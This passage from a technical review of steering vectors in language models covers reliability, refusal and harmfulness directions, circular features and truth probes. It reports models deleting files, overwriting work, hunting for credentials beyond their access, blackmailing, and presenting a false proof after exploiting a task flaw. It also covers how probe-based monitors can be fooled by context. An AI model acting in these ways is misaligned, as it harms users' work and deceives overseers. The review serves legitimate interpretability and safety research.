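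Randomising the letters when extracting the vectors didn't stop the models from being easier to steer towards one letter, and which letter depended on the dataset. A balanced contrast set evidently doesn't guarantee that the model responds to the vector in the same way for both letters. In some datasets, much of the variation was unrelated to the letters or to the words "Yes" and "No", and remained unexplained.

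### Predictors of reliable steering

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to predict which vectors would be reliable, using 36 similar datasets and the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions overall, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the dataset. Two properties of the training activations predicted a larger average effect and fewer reversals.

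Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between paired texts had a high cosine similarity to their average. Difference-in-means uses this average as the concept vector, which can hide disagreement between the pairs. If two pairs have differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the vector is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to it. Differences of (2, 4) and (2, −4) give the same vector, but their similarity to it is only 0.45.

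The other is how well the two groups separate along the vector. They measure this with the discriminability index,

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections of the two groups and v₊ and v₋ are their variances. If the averages are 2 apart and both variances are 1, d′ is 2. If the variances are 16, d′ is 0.5, and the groups overlap heavily.

Using more training texts is unlikely to make an unreliable vector reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the master's thesis that extends this work, compared vectors from small samples with vectors from 500 pairs. For most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those from 500. The experiments used 250 pairs, so more data would have changed most of the vectors very little, including unreliable ones. Braun attributes the unreliability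 to some behaviours being poorly approximated by a single direction.

Both predictors can be computed before steering, which makes them useful for rejecting bad vectors. But neither can reveal an inverted one. If the projections follow a normal distribution with equal variances, the AUC of 0.97 for Qwen's wealth vector corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7. That is good separation, and the vector did steer consistently, only in the wrong direction. (Braun and colleagues steered the residual stream of a different model, so the two findings don't contradict each other.)

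A vector that passes these checks can still become less reliable when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues extracted vectors with one prompt and used them with others, such as ones that added an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, though less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient for developers, who often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

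### Emotion vectors and destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

The sign of a vector's effect can also depend on which behaviour researchers measure. Adding "calm" to Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced blackmail and cheating, while adding "desperate" increased them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reports that positive emotion vectors had nearly the opposite effect on another kind of misbehaviour.

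The experiment studied destructive actions during programming work, such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting another developer's work. Anthropic took real internal sessions in which this had happened, cut them off just before the destructive action and had the model continue each one many times. The model was an earlier version of Mythos Preview, in which the problem was more pronounced.

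| Vectors added | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

Activations in unsteered sessions showed the same pattern. The steps before a destructive action had higher projections on the positive emotion vectors, and lower projections on the negative emotion and careful persona vectors, than similar moments when the model stopped to think.

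Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risk. This could explain why the sign of their effect differs between behaviours, since thinking for longer helps a model notice that it is about to delete the wrong files but may do less to prevent blackmail, which takes some planning. To test this, one could add the same vectors while holding the amount of thinking fixed. If the "relaxed" vector then no longer increased destructive actions, its effect would have come from the reduced thinking.

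The same system card reports that projections on "desperate" sometimes rose before Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a task. In one case, the model was trying to prove an inequality that has no proof. The projection rose during its failed attempts and dropped when it settled for a trivial case. Eventually, projections on "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it confidently presented an incorrect proof. This agrees with the results from Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic reports only activations here, not steering results. Repeated failure could have both raised the "desperate" projection and independently made cheating more likely.

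Negative emotions appear to protect against destructive actions but also to precede cheating. Both can be true because "negative" covers very different emotions. "Paranoia" may encourage caution, as "nervous" seemed to in Sonnet 4.5, while "desperate" may encourage the model to try anything. The system card doesn't report how adding "desperate" affects the rate of destructive actions, which would be the most direct comparison.

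Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes another explanation, that the vectors track the kind of situation the model is in and correspond to emotions only because people use emotional language to describe situations. A "desperate" activation would then represent an agent running out of options, and a "relaxed" one an agent with a clear path ahead. Paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, would have the same effect because both suggest a situation that calls for care.

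The idea fits the results, but it could also fit many other results. Peiris also finds it odd that "satisfied" would rise for an incorrect proof if the vectors tracked emotions, but people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs. It would be more informative to run a proposed test of whether sparse-autoencoder features for cheating activate before the projection on "desperate" rises. If they do, desperation is less likely to be the cause of the cheating.

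Some directions in Mythos Preview can affect a behaviour the same way whether they are added or subtracted. In one session, the model searched the computer's memory for credentials it hadn't been given. Anthropic steered it with a sparse-autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered it and worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced it, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

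Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness. A small amount can make the action more salient, while a larger amount triggers a refusal. In some other sessions, moderate steering increased the misbehaviour before refusals became dominant at higher strengths. The feature would fail Torop and colleagues' third condition because the effect doesn't change steadily with strength. But a researcher who compared only strong positive steering with no steering would see the misbehaviour decrease and might wrongly conclude that the feature was inverted.

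## Other things a labelled vector may encode

The Mythos Preview feature for unsafe code seemed to represent both a risky action and its wrongness, so its label described only part of it. A concept vector can have the same problem even if it separates texts well, steers the output in the intended direction and has a larger effect than random vectors. It may encode something that usually accompanies the concept, or change the output through a part of the network that ordinary text does not normally activate. Many other vectors may steer just as well, and the label may go beyond what the tests have shown.

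### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. If researchers subtract the average activation on accepted harmless requests from the average on refused harmful ones, the vector contains both differences:

v = harmfulness + refusal

If adding a vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, the vector could encode either harmfulness or refusal. It may cause the model to classify the requests as harmful, or it may make refusal more likely without changing that classification.

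Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, extracted two vectors from each of three chat models. For the harmfulness vector, they compared harmful with harmless instructions at the last token of the instruction. For the refusal vector, they compared refused with accepted instructions at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing tokens. Both vectors made the models refuse harmless instructions, and on Llama 3 the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness vector and 100% with the refusal vector. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was only about 0.1 on Llama 2, but a low similarity doesn't show what either vector encodes.

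The reply-inversion task separates the two readings by making "No" the answer for a harmless request. After an instruction such as how to kill the lights in a room, the prompt asks whether it could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The two labels then predict different answers:

| What the added vector encodes | Response to the harmless instruction alone | Answer to the question about harm |
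|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Refusal | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refusal | "No" |

On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness vector changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left them at "No". Results were similar with the other models and other wordings of the question.

The "No" is weak evidence by itself, because the model also gives this answer without steering, so a vector with no effect would produce the same result. Subtracting the refusal vector is more informative, because this tended to produce "Certainly" even though the instruction was still harmless. If the vector encoded harmfulness, subtracting it should have made "No" even more likely.

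The vector labelled "refusal" may promote words like "No" and "Sorry" more than a decision to decline, since a model that answers "No" to a question hasn't refused to answer it. Zhao and colleagues think the vector mainly encodes surface-level signals. One could test this by not telling the model which two answers to choose from. A vector for declining should then make the model decline to judge the request.

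The same design works for other concepts that usually occur together. For example, a sycophancy vector might only promote agreement words such as "Yes". If the prompt asks whether the user is mistaken, the flattering answer is "No", so the two explanations predict different answers.

### A pathway that ordinary text leaves idle

A vector can detect a concept with one of its components and change the output with another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. (It is unrelated to the one that top-scoring passages produced in BERT.) They studied activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one text but replace part of its activation with the value from another text. Patching along a unit vector v from text A into text B gives

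h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

so B gets A's projection on v and keeps everything at a right angle to it.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and only the second affects later layers. Texts with the concept have the activation (4, 0), and texts without it have (0, 0). The first number distinguishes the two groups perfectly but has no effect on the output, while the second could change the output but is always zero. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

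Now let v be (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two. The projections are 2.8 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, so v detects the concept. Patching along v from a text with the concept into one without it gives

(0, 0) + 2.8 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (2, 2)

The second number rises from 0 to 2, which never happens in ordinary text, and this changes the output. Copying the whole activation, (4, 0), would not have changed the output.

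To test for this, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the vector that doesn't affect later layers and patch along the rest. In the example, this leaves (0, 1). Both texts have a projection of 0 on it, so the patch no longer has any effect.

Their main experiment used GPT-2 Small and sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary", and it relies partly on which name came first. The researchers looked for a direction that encodes this order using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They applied it to the hidden activations of one MLP, where at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output of the next matrix.

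| What they patched in the MLP | Reduction in the preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% |

The learned direction had a much larger effect than the entire activation that contains it, but removing the direction's ignored part eliminated most of this effect. A direction learned in the residual stream passed the same test, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

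Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The patch changes few answers even though it removes 46.7% of GPT-2's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, because GPT-2 normally favours that name by about 33 to 1 and still favours it by about 6 to 1 after the patch. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a contribution matters because several parts of a model often share a task, and three like this one would change the answer.

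The reply's main technical objection is that the test also rejects good directions. In a toy network from the original paper, an input x becomes (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, but removing the part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5 along the full direction but only from 1 to 1.8 along the remainder, an increase 20% as large.

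This result depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. But the same happens with the supposedly illusory direction in this network, so both directions pass the rescaled test. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating its coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. The example therefore gives little evidence about real models.

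In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to measure how often the problem occurs by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. They then trained directions on the altered models for a task in which the possible answers were "he" and "she". When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches along these directions worked mainly through the pathways. Training a direction for a large effect therefore tends to find an inactive pathway if there is one.

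The results were more reassuring in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons activating outside their normal range. The share was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but in that test the researchers had prevented the training from using the directions that normally carry the information.

To find these cases, Liu and Chen kept every later neuron within the range it has on ordinary texts with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. When the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, this test identified the patches that relied on them with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, so the low rates in unmodified models could be underestimates. Checking how close the patched activation was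 to its nearest ordinary one did worse than guessing in the "he" and "she" task.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a simpler check, comparing the effect of patching along the learned direction with that of patching the whole activation. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the two-number example, patching along v adds (2, 2) and patching along the perpendicular direction adds (2, −2). Their effects on the output cancel, so patching the whole activation does nothing. A direction can therefore outperform the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the opposite way, which doesn't mean that the direction isolates the concept better.

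How much a direction's effect exceeds that of changing the whole input or residual stream depends largely on its training objective. In a test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to make the intended answer as likely as possible had three times the effect of changing the entire input. Training it to match that effect instead removed most of the excess. Even the GPT-2 direction that passed the original test is somewhat inflated by this standard, because it scored 140.7%, while patching the whole residual stream scored 123.6%.

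Difference-in-means is less exposed to this problem than methods that train vectors on the model's responses, because it doesn't use the output. In the two-number example it gives (4, 0), which detects the concept but has no effect when added, so it wouldn't be mistaken for a vector that controls the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) relies on similar safeguards, since its method doesn't choose directions by their patching effect and its experiments patch the residual stream.

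### Different vectors with similar effects

Even if a concept has a single true direction, steering often can't show which of several candidate vectors is closest to it. Braun compared seven types of prompt for extracting vectors from Llama 2. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had different directions but steered about equally well overall. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt also tended to be hard with the others.

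There is a simple reason why vectors with different directions can have the same effect. For a small change in the activation h, the model's output scores o are approximately

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where the matrix J lists how much each output score changes with each number in the activation. If later layers ignore a vector v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding v + v₀ therefore has exactly the same effect on the output as adding v. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same steering effect.

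For example, if later layers ignore the third number of an activation, adding (1, 2, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 2, 20), although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.11. Projections onto the two vectors measure different things, however. Suppose the third number shows whether a text is in French. Projections onto the second vector then mostly detect French, even if adding that vector makes the model calmer. A developer who confirmed the "calm" label by steering and then used the vector to monitor a model would mostly be detecting French rather than calm.

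*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this algebra to argue that behaviour alone cannot identify a steering vector. The algebra is correct for small changes, but it requires a direction that has no effect on later layers for any prompt, and it is less clear how many such directions a real model has. The paper estimates the number from how little activations vary. Over 200 prompts, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions.

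That is not good evidence that later layers ignore the rest. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions, whatever the model does. A direction along which activations hardly vary may also still affect the output, as the dormant direction does. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between low variation and lack of effect.

They also added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. The trait scores differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen2.5-3B, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. However, the added vectors had a length of 1. If a steering vector is ten times as long, adding one of these turns it by only 6 degrees, so similar scores would be unsurprising.

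In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and equal to it in length, and measured the output scores directly. On Qwen, steering for formality moved these scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9, so it clearly affected the later layers. The two researchers have therefore shown that different vectors can produce similar amounts of a trait, but not that these vectors produce the same behaviour.

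Steering with the difference between two vectors v₁ and v₂ that share a label is a more direct test of whether they are equivalent. If they are, J(v₁ − v₂) = 0, so the steering should change nothing. If it makes the answers longer or more formal, the two vectors have different side effects, and at least one of them encodes something its label doesn't describe.

### The dispute over functional emotions

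Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that Claude has "functional emotions". Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, summarise this as the claim that Claude has patterns of perception and behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion. Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything. The steering results are important evidence for functional emotions in this limited sense. Goldenberg and Gross report that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0%.

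The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this label goes too far. In their view, an emotion has to interpret a situation in its context and reorganise how the system processes information in response. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. They don't require conscious feeling, and they don't object to Claude's lack of a body.

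They find partial evidence that Claude interprets situations in this way. But they object that a consistent vector for fear looks more like the learned meaning of a word than like an emotion, because the neural activity associated with a human emotion varies. A meta-analysis of hundreds of neuroimaging studies found no brain regions consistently and specifically linked to particular emotions.

Averaging activations over 1,200 stories gives one vector for fear no matter how much the individual activations differ, so the vector doesn't show whether Claude represents fear in one way or in many. To find out, researchers would have to compare the activations for individual stories with the average, as Braun and colleagues did for other behaviours.

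The objection about processing is stronger. Anthropic mostly measured what Claude wrote and chose, but Goldenberg and Gross want evidence of lasting changes in attention, processing speed and the kinds of response that follow. They see no such changes in Claude, partly because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. A fixed structure doesn't rule them out, though, because attention between tokens already varies with the text, and an added vector can change it further. Researchers could check whether adding the "afraid" vector concentrates attention on the threatening parts of a prompt.

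In the experiment on destructive actions in Mythos Preview, negative emotion vectors made the model think for longer, so the experiment comes close to a test of decision speed. The vectors changed how the model arrived at an action, but the effect doesn't closely resemble human fear, which speeds up decisions about threats.

Much of the disagreement is about which of these claims the word "emotion" makes:

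| Claim about the "desperate" vector | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| It responds to desperate situations | Projections on many kinds of text |
| It makes Claude act as a desperate person might | Steering experiments on blackmail and cheating |
| It reorganises Claude's processing as an emotion would | Very little |
| Claude feels desperate | None of these tests could show this |

Anthropic's term fits the first two claims, while Goldenberg and Gross use the word only for systems of which the third is also true. The experiments support calling it a vector for desperation, as long as nobody treats the label as evidence for the last two claims.

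### "Evil" and dread

Even a modest label can differ from the model's concept. One experiment followed Anthropic's recipe for an "evil" persona vector in Qwen2.5-7B. With the vector added, a judge model gave the answers an average evil score of 93 out of 100. The experimenters then added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, using the steered answers as examples. When they asked the model what the word meant, it described something closer to existential dread than to evil. A word trained the same way for sycophancy turned out to mean something like warmth.

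The idea was also tested on text, because a model's description of an invented word could easily be wrong. When prompted for answers that were dreadful but not evil, the model wrote text that projected about as highly on the "evil" vector as the steered answers did, but its average evil score was only 19. Answers that were evil but not dreadful also projected highly, though slightly less so. The vector therefore responds to both dreadfulness and evil, at least in this one small model.

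A vector labelled "evil" may encode a style of speech because of the contrast set used to extract it. A model told to be evil tends to use gloomy, theatrical language, whereas someone planning a fraud may sound pleasant. A monitor based on this vector might flag a bleak poem and miss the fraud.

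## Concepts that need more than one direction

Better texts, such as ones that include gloomy people who mean no harm, might fix the "evil" vector, but they won't help if the model doesn't represent a concept along one fixed direction. A concept may occupy a plane or a curve, several directions may each produce it, or its direction may change with context. Difference-in-means returns a single vector in all of these cases, and the vector itself doesn't show that anything is missing.

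### Seven days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They found these circles by grouping sparse-autoencoder features with similar vectors and plotting what each group reconstructs.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude together are reducible, because each could have its own direction. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other.

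Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so Monday minus the average is (1, 0).

| Day | Position | Projection on the Monday vector |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.22 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.90 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 |
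| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.22 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 |

This is a good Monday detector, since a cutoff of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day. It cannot tell Tuesday from Sunday, though.

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), reversing Monday's vector gives (−1, 0), which points halfway between Thursday and Friday. Neither day is the opposite of Monday in any ordinary sense. With twelve months on the circle, reversing January would give July, which looks like a meaningful opposite but comes from the same arithmetic.

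Steering with a single vector also causes problems. Adding the Monday vector once to Thursday gives (0.10, 0.43), which points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding it five times gives (4.10, 0.43), which is close to Monday's direction but about four times as far from the centre as any day. Moving Thursday to Monday requires adding Monday minus Thursday, (1.90, −0.43), and each starting day needs a different vector. For the same reason, no single vector moves every day to the next. Moving from Monday to Tuesday requires adding (−0.38, 0.78), while moving from Thursday to Friday requires adding (0, −0.87).

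Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by asking them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, when guessing would average 7, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

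### The space between the days

If the circle is continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, perhaps late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late" moved a day's representation towards the next day and "very early" moved it towards the previous one.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea further, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the days in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

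Prompts that left two days possible didn't fill the gap either. The activation usually stayed on the line from the centre to one of the two days, but moved inwards. When both days were equally likely, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt made one day certain.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The later activations and the output changed little near each day and abruptly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. The reverse of Monday would then lie in a gap, where a small, irrelevant difference might determine whether the model treats it as Thursday or Friday.

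The researchers acknowledge that weekdays are a favourable case for this conclusion, because there are only seven. A count can take many more values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters along curves that occupy only a few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues compare the sparse-autoencoder features along these curves to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

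When the activations for a concept lie on a curve, a vector can detect the concept well but control it poorly. Suppose the activations for low counts are at (1, 0), medium counts at (0, 1) and high counts at (−1, 0). High minus low is (−2, 0), and projecting onto it puts the three in the right order. But adding half of it to the activation for a low count gives (0, 0), which isn't the activation for a medium count or any other.

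*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats such shapes formally, relating the geometry of the activations to the structure of the concept. On a curve like this one, the path from low to high matters as well as its endpoints.

### Several directions with the same effect

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that language models can have multi-dimensional cones in which any direction can control refusal. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few vectors in which no weight is negative.

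Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) span such a cone, and half of the refused prompts have an activation of (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). With accepted prompts at (0, 0), difference-in-means returns (0.5, 0.5). This vector detects both kinds of refusal, and adding it causes refusal. Ablating its direction works less well, because an activation of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5), which keeps half its strength along the first direction. Researchers would have to ablate the whole plane to remove both directions.

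The reversed vector, (−0.5, −0.5), lies outside the cone. Even if every direction in the cone causes refusal, we can't infer from that what subtracting one of them does.

Two vectors can also steer alike because they differ only in a component that later layers ignore, as (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 20) did earlier. To distinguish this case from the cone, one can project the first vector out of the second and steer with the remainder. For that pair, the remainder is (0, 0, 20), which does nothing. For two directions in the cone, such as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it is (0, 0.8), which still causes refusal.

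### Truth and the word "not"

Researchers have tested transfer most thoroughly for truth, because a truth vector that worked everywhere could serve as a lie detector. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that true and false statements separate along a direction, and that such directions often carry over to new topics but less well to negated statements. Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained this with two directions, one for truth in general and one that changes sign when a statement contains a negation.

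The following numbers, which are invented, show how this can mislead a single vector:

| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| With "not" | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

Difference-in-means on the statements without "not" gives (2, 4). Its dot product with a true negated statement is 2 − 8 = −6, and with a false one it is 6, so the vector misclassifies every negated statement. Extracting the vector from equal numbers of statements with and without "not" gives (2, 0), which classifies all four kinds of statement correctly.

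Adding the missing kind of text to the contrast set works here because researchers know what is missing. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) were more doubtful about such lie detectors after finding that the probes they tested failed to generalise in basic ways, including to negated statements.

### Truth over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of transfer in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model itself, each with both possible answers. A logistic regression on the activations at "Yes" or "No" learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

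For every question, they subtracted the score of the non-factual answer from that of the factual one, and they added up the differences:

margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If the factual answer scores 3 and the wrong answer scores −2, the question contributes 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, because the probe now scores the wrong answer higher.

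Lampinen and colleagues made the margin negative with a short prompt that told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe's scores also flipped. The probe may therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. To prevent this, the researchers trained a new probe on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt.

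They then put one of two ready-made conversations before the questions. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe still had a positive margin on general facts, but on questions about the topic of the conversation the margin became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

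| Questions | Accuracy without a conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The right answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute, so the result for chakras is clearer. A monitor using this probe would have classified false claims about chakras as factual in a conversation where it was needed.

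Lampinen and colleagues think that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin rose and fell with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. Another possibility is that the new probe still detects the answer that fits the current speaker. Training on opposite day teaches the probe to ignore an explicit instruction to give wrong answers, but a model playing a believer in chakras has no such instruction. In that case, the direction may have kept its meaning, and the label "factual" was always wrong.

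The effect also occurred in the 12B version of Gemma 3, but hardly at all in the 4B version. Larger models might therefore need more testing before anyone relies on a truth vector, though this evidence comes from only a few conversations.

They tested steering with a separate vector, extracted at the token before the answer. Adding it normally made the model more likely to say "Yes", and it did so in the consciousness conversation. After the chakras conversation, however, it made "Yes" less likely. The usual sweep over steering strengths on short prompts would not have revealed this reversal.

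### Emotions from one token to the next

Emotion vectors depend on context in a milder way, since the label can stay correct while the person it applies to changes. For the eight-prompt test described earlier, Sofroniew and colleagues chose user messages whose tone should differ from that of Claude's reply, such as a cheerful remark about ignoring chest pains. Projections onto these vectors at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon before the reply.

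The researchers also looked at how long an emotion lasts. In two versions of a prompt, a user says a ten-year marriage has been really "good" or really "hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In the early layers, projections on the "happy" vector differed mostly at the changed word. In the late layers, some of the difference persisted through the description of the party, and it was large again just before Claude's reply.

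Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. They found no lasting activity that would amount to a mood of the Assistant. Claude can still use attention to retrieve information about earlier emotions, so a low projection on "desperate" at one token doesn't mean that desperation has stopped influencing Claude. The average projection over a transcript isn't a good measure of Claude's mood either, because it includes the emotions of the user and of anyone they talk about.

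### The range of a single vector

Single vectors can still be useful despite these failures. In the example, the Monday vector still detects Monday perfectly, so someone who only needs to do that can ignore the circle. Lampinen and colleagues' probe kept working on general facts in both conversations, and the vectors that Tan and colleagues tested usually kept working when the prompt changed.

A vector also works better over short distances, since a small part of a curve is almost straight. On a circle, a straight step along the tangent as long as a 10-degree arc ends only 1.5% too far from the centre. A step as long as the 51-degree arc from one day of the week to the next ends 34% too far out and covers only 42 degrees.

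It would therefore help if researchers stated the conditions under which they tested a vector, including the layer, the kinds of text, the length of the conversations and the steering strengths. Others could then check a specific claim, such as "This vector detects calm in short English messages."

Some of the usual checks can fail to show that related concepts lie on a circle. Braun and colleagues found steering more reliable when the differences between paired texts resemble their average. If Monday is paired equally often with each of the other six days, the cosine similarities between the differences and their average have a mean of 0.73, which is high enough to raise little concern. Plotting the average activations of all seven days would reveal the circle. Extracting vectors for several related concepts is therefore useful even when only one is needed.

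### Steering that depends on the activation

A simple alternative keeps the vector and changes the strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) calculates the strength from the activation itself:

h′ = h + (c·h + b)d

Here d is the steering vector, and the method learns c and b for each layer. If c is zero, this is ordinary steering with strength b. If d is a unit vector u, c is −u, and b is the average projection μ, this is ablation to the average. The strength can also change sign, so in principle the method could add a vector in one conversation and subtract it in another.

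Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, let the direction change too. They train a function f that gives an activation a higher score the more it resembles texts with the concept, and they steer along its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest:

h′ = h + α∇f(h)

On the circle, f could be −½ times the squared distance from Monday. Its gradient is Monday minus the current activation. This gradient is (1.90, −0.43) at Thursday and (0.38, 0.78) at Sunday. With α = 1, every day moves exactly to Monday, which no constant vector can do.

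Li and colleagues use a small neural network for f. It works in a space that several layers share, so that the changes at different layers reinforce each other. They compared the vector field with difference-in-means on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as wealth-seeking and narcissism. On Llama-2-7B, difference-in-means at several layers raised the average accuracy from 52.0% to 64.3%, and the vector field raised it to 87.2%. Difference-in-means moved 54.4% of the questions in the intended direction, and the vector field moved 82.2%.

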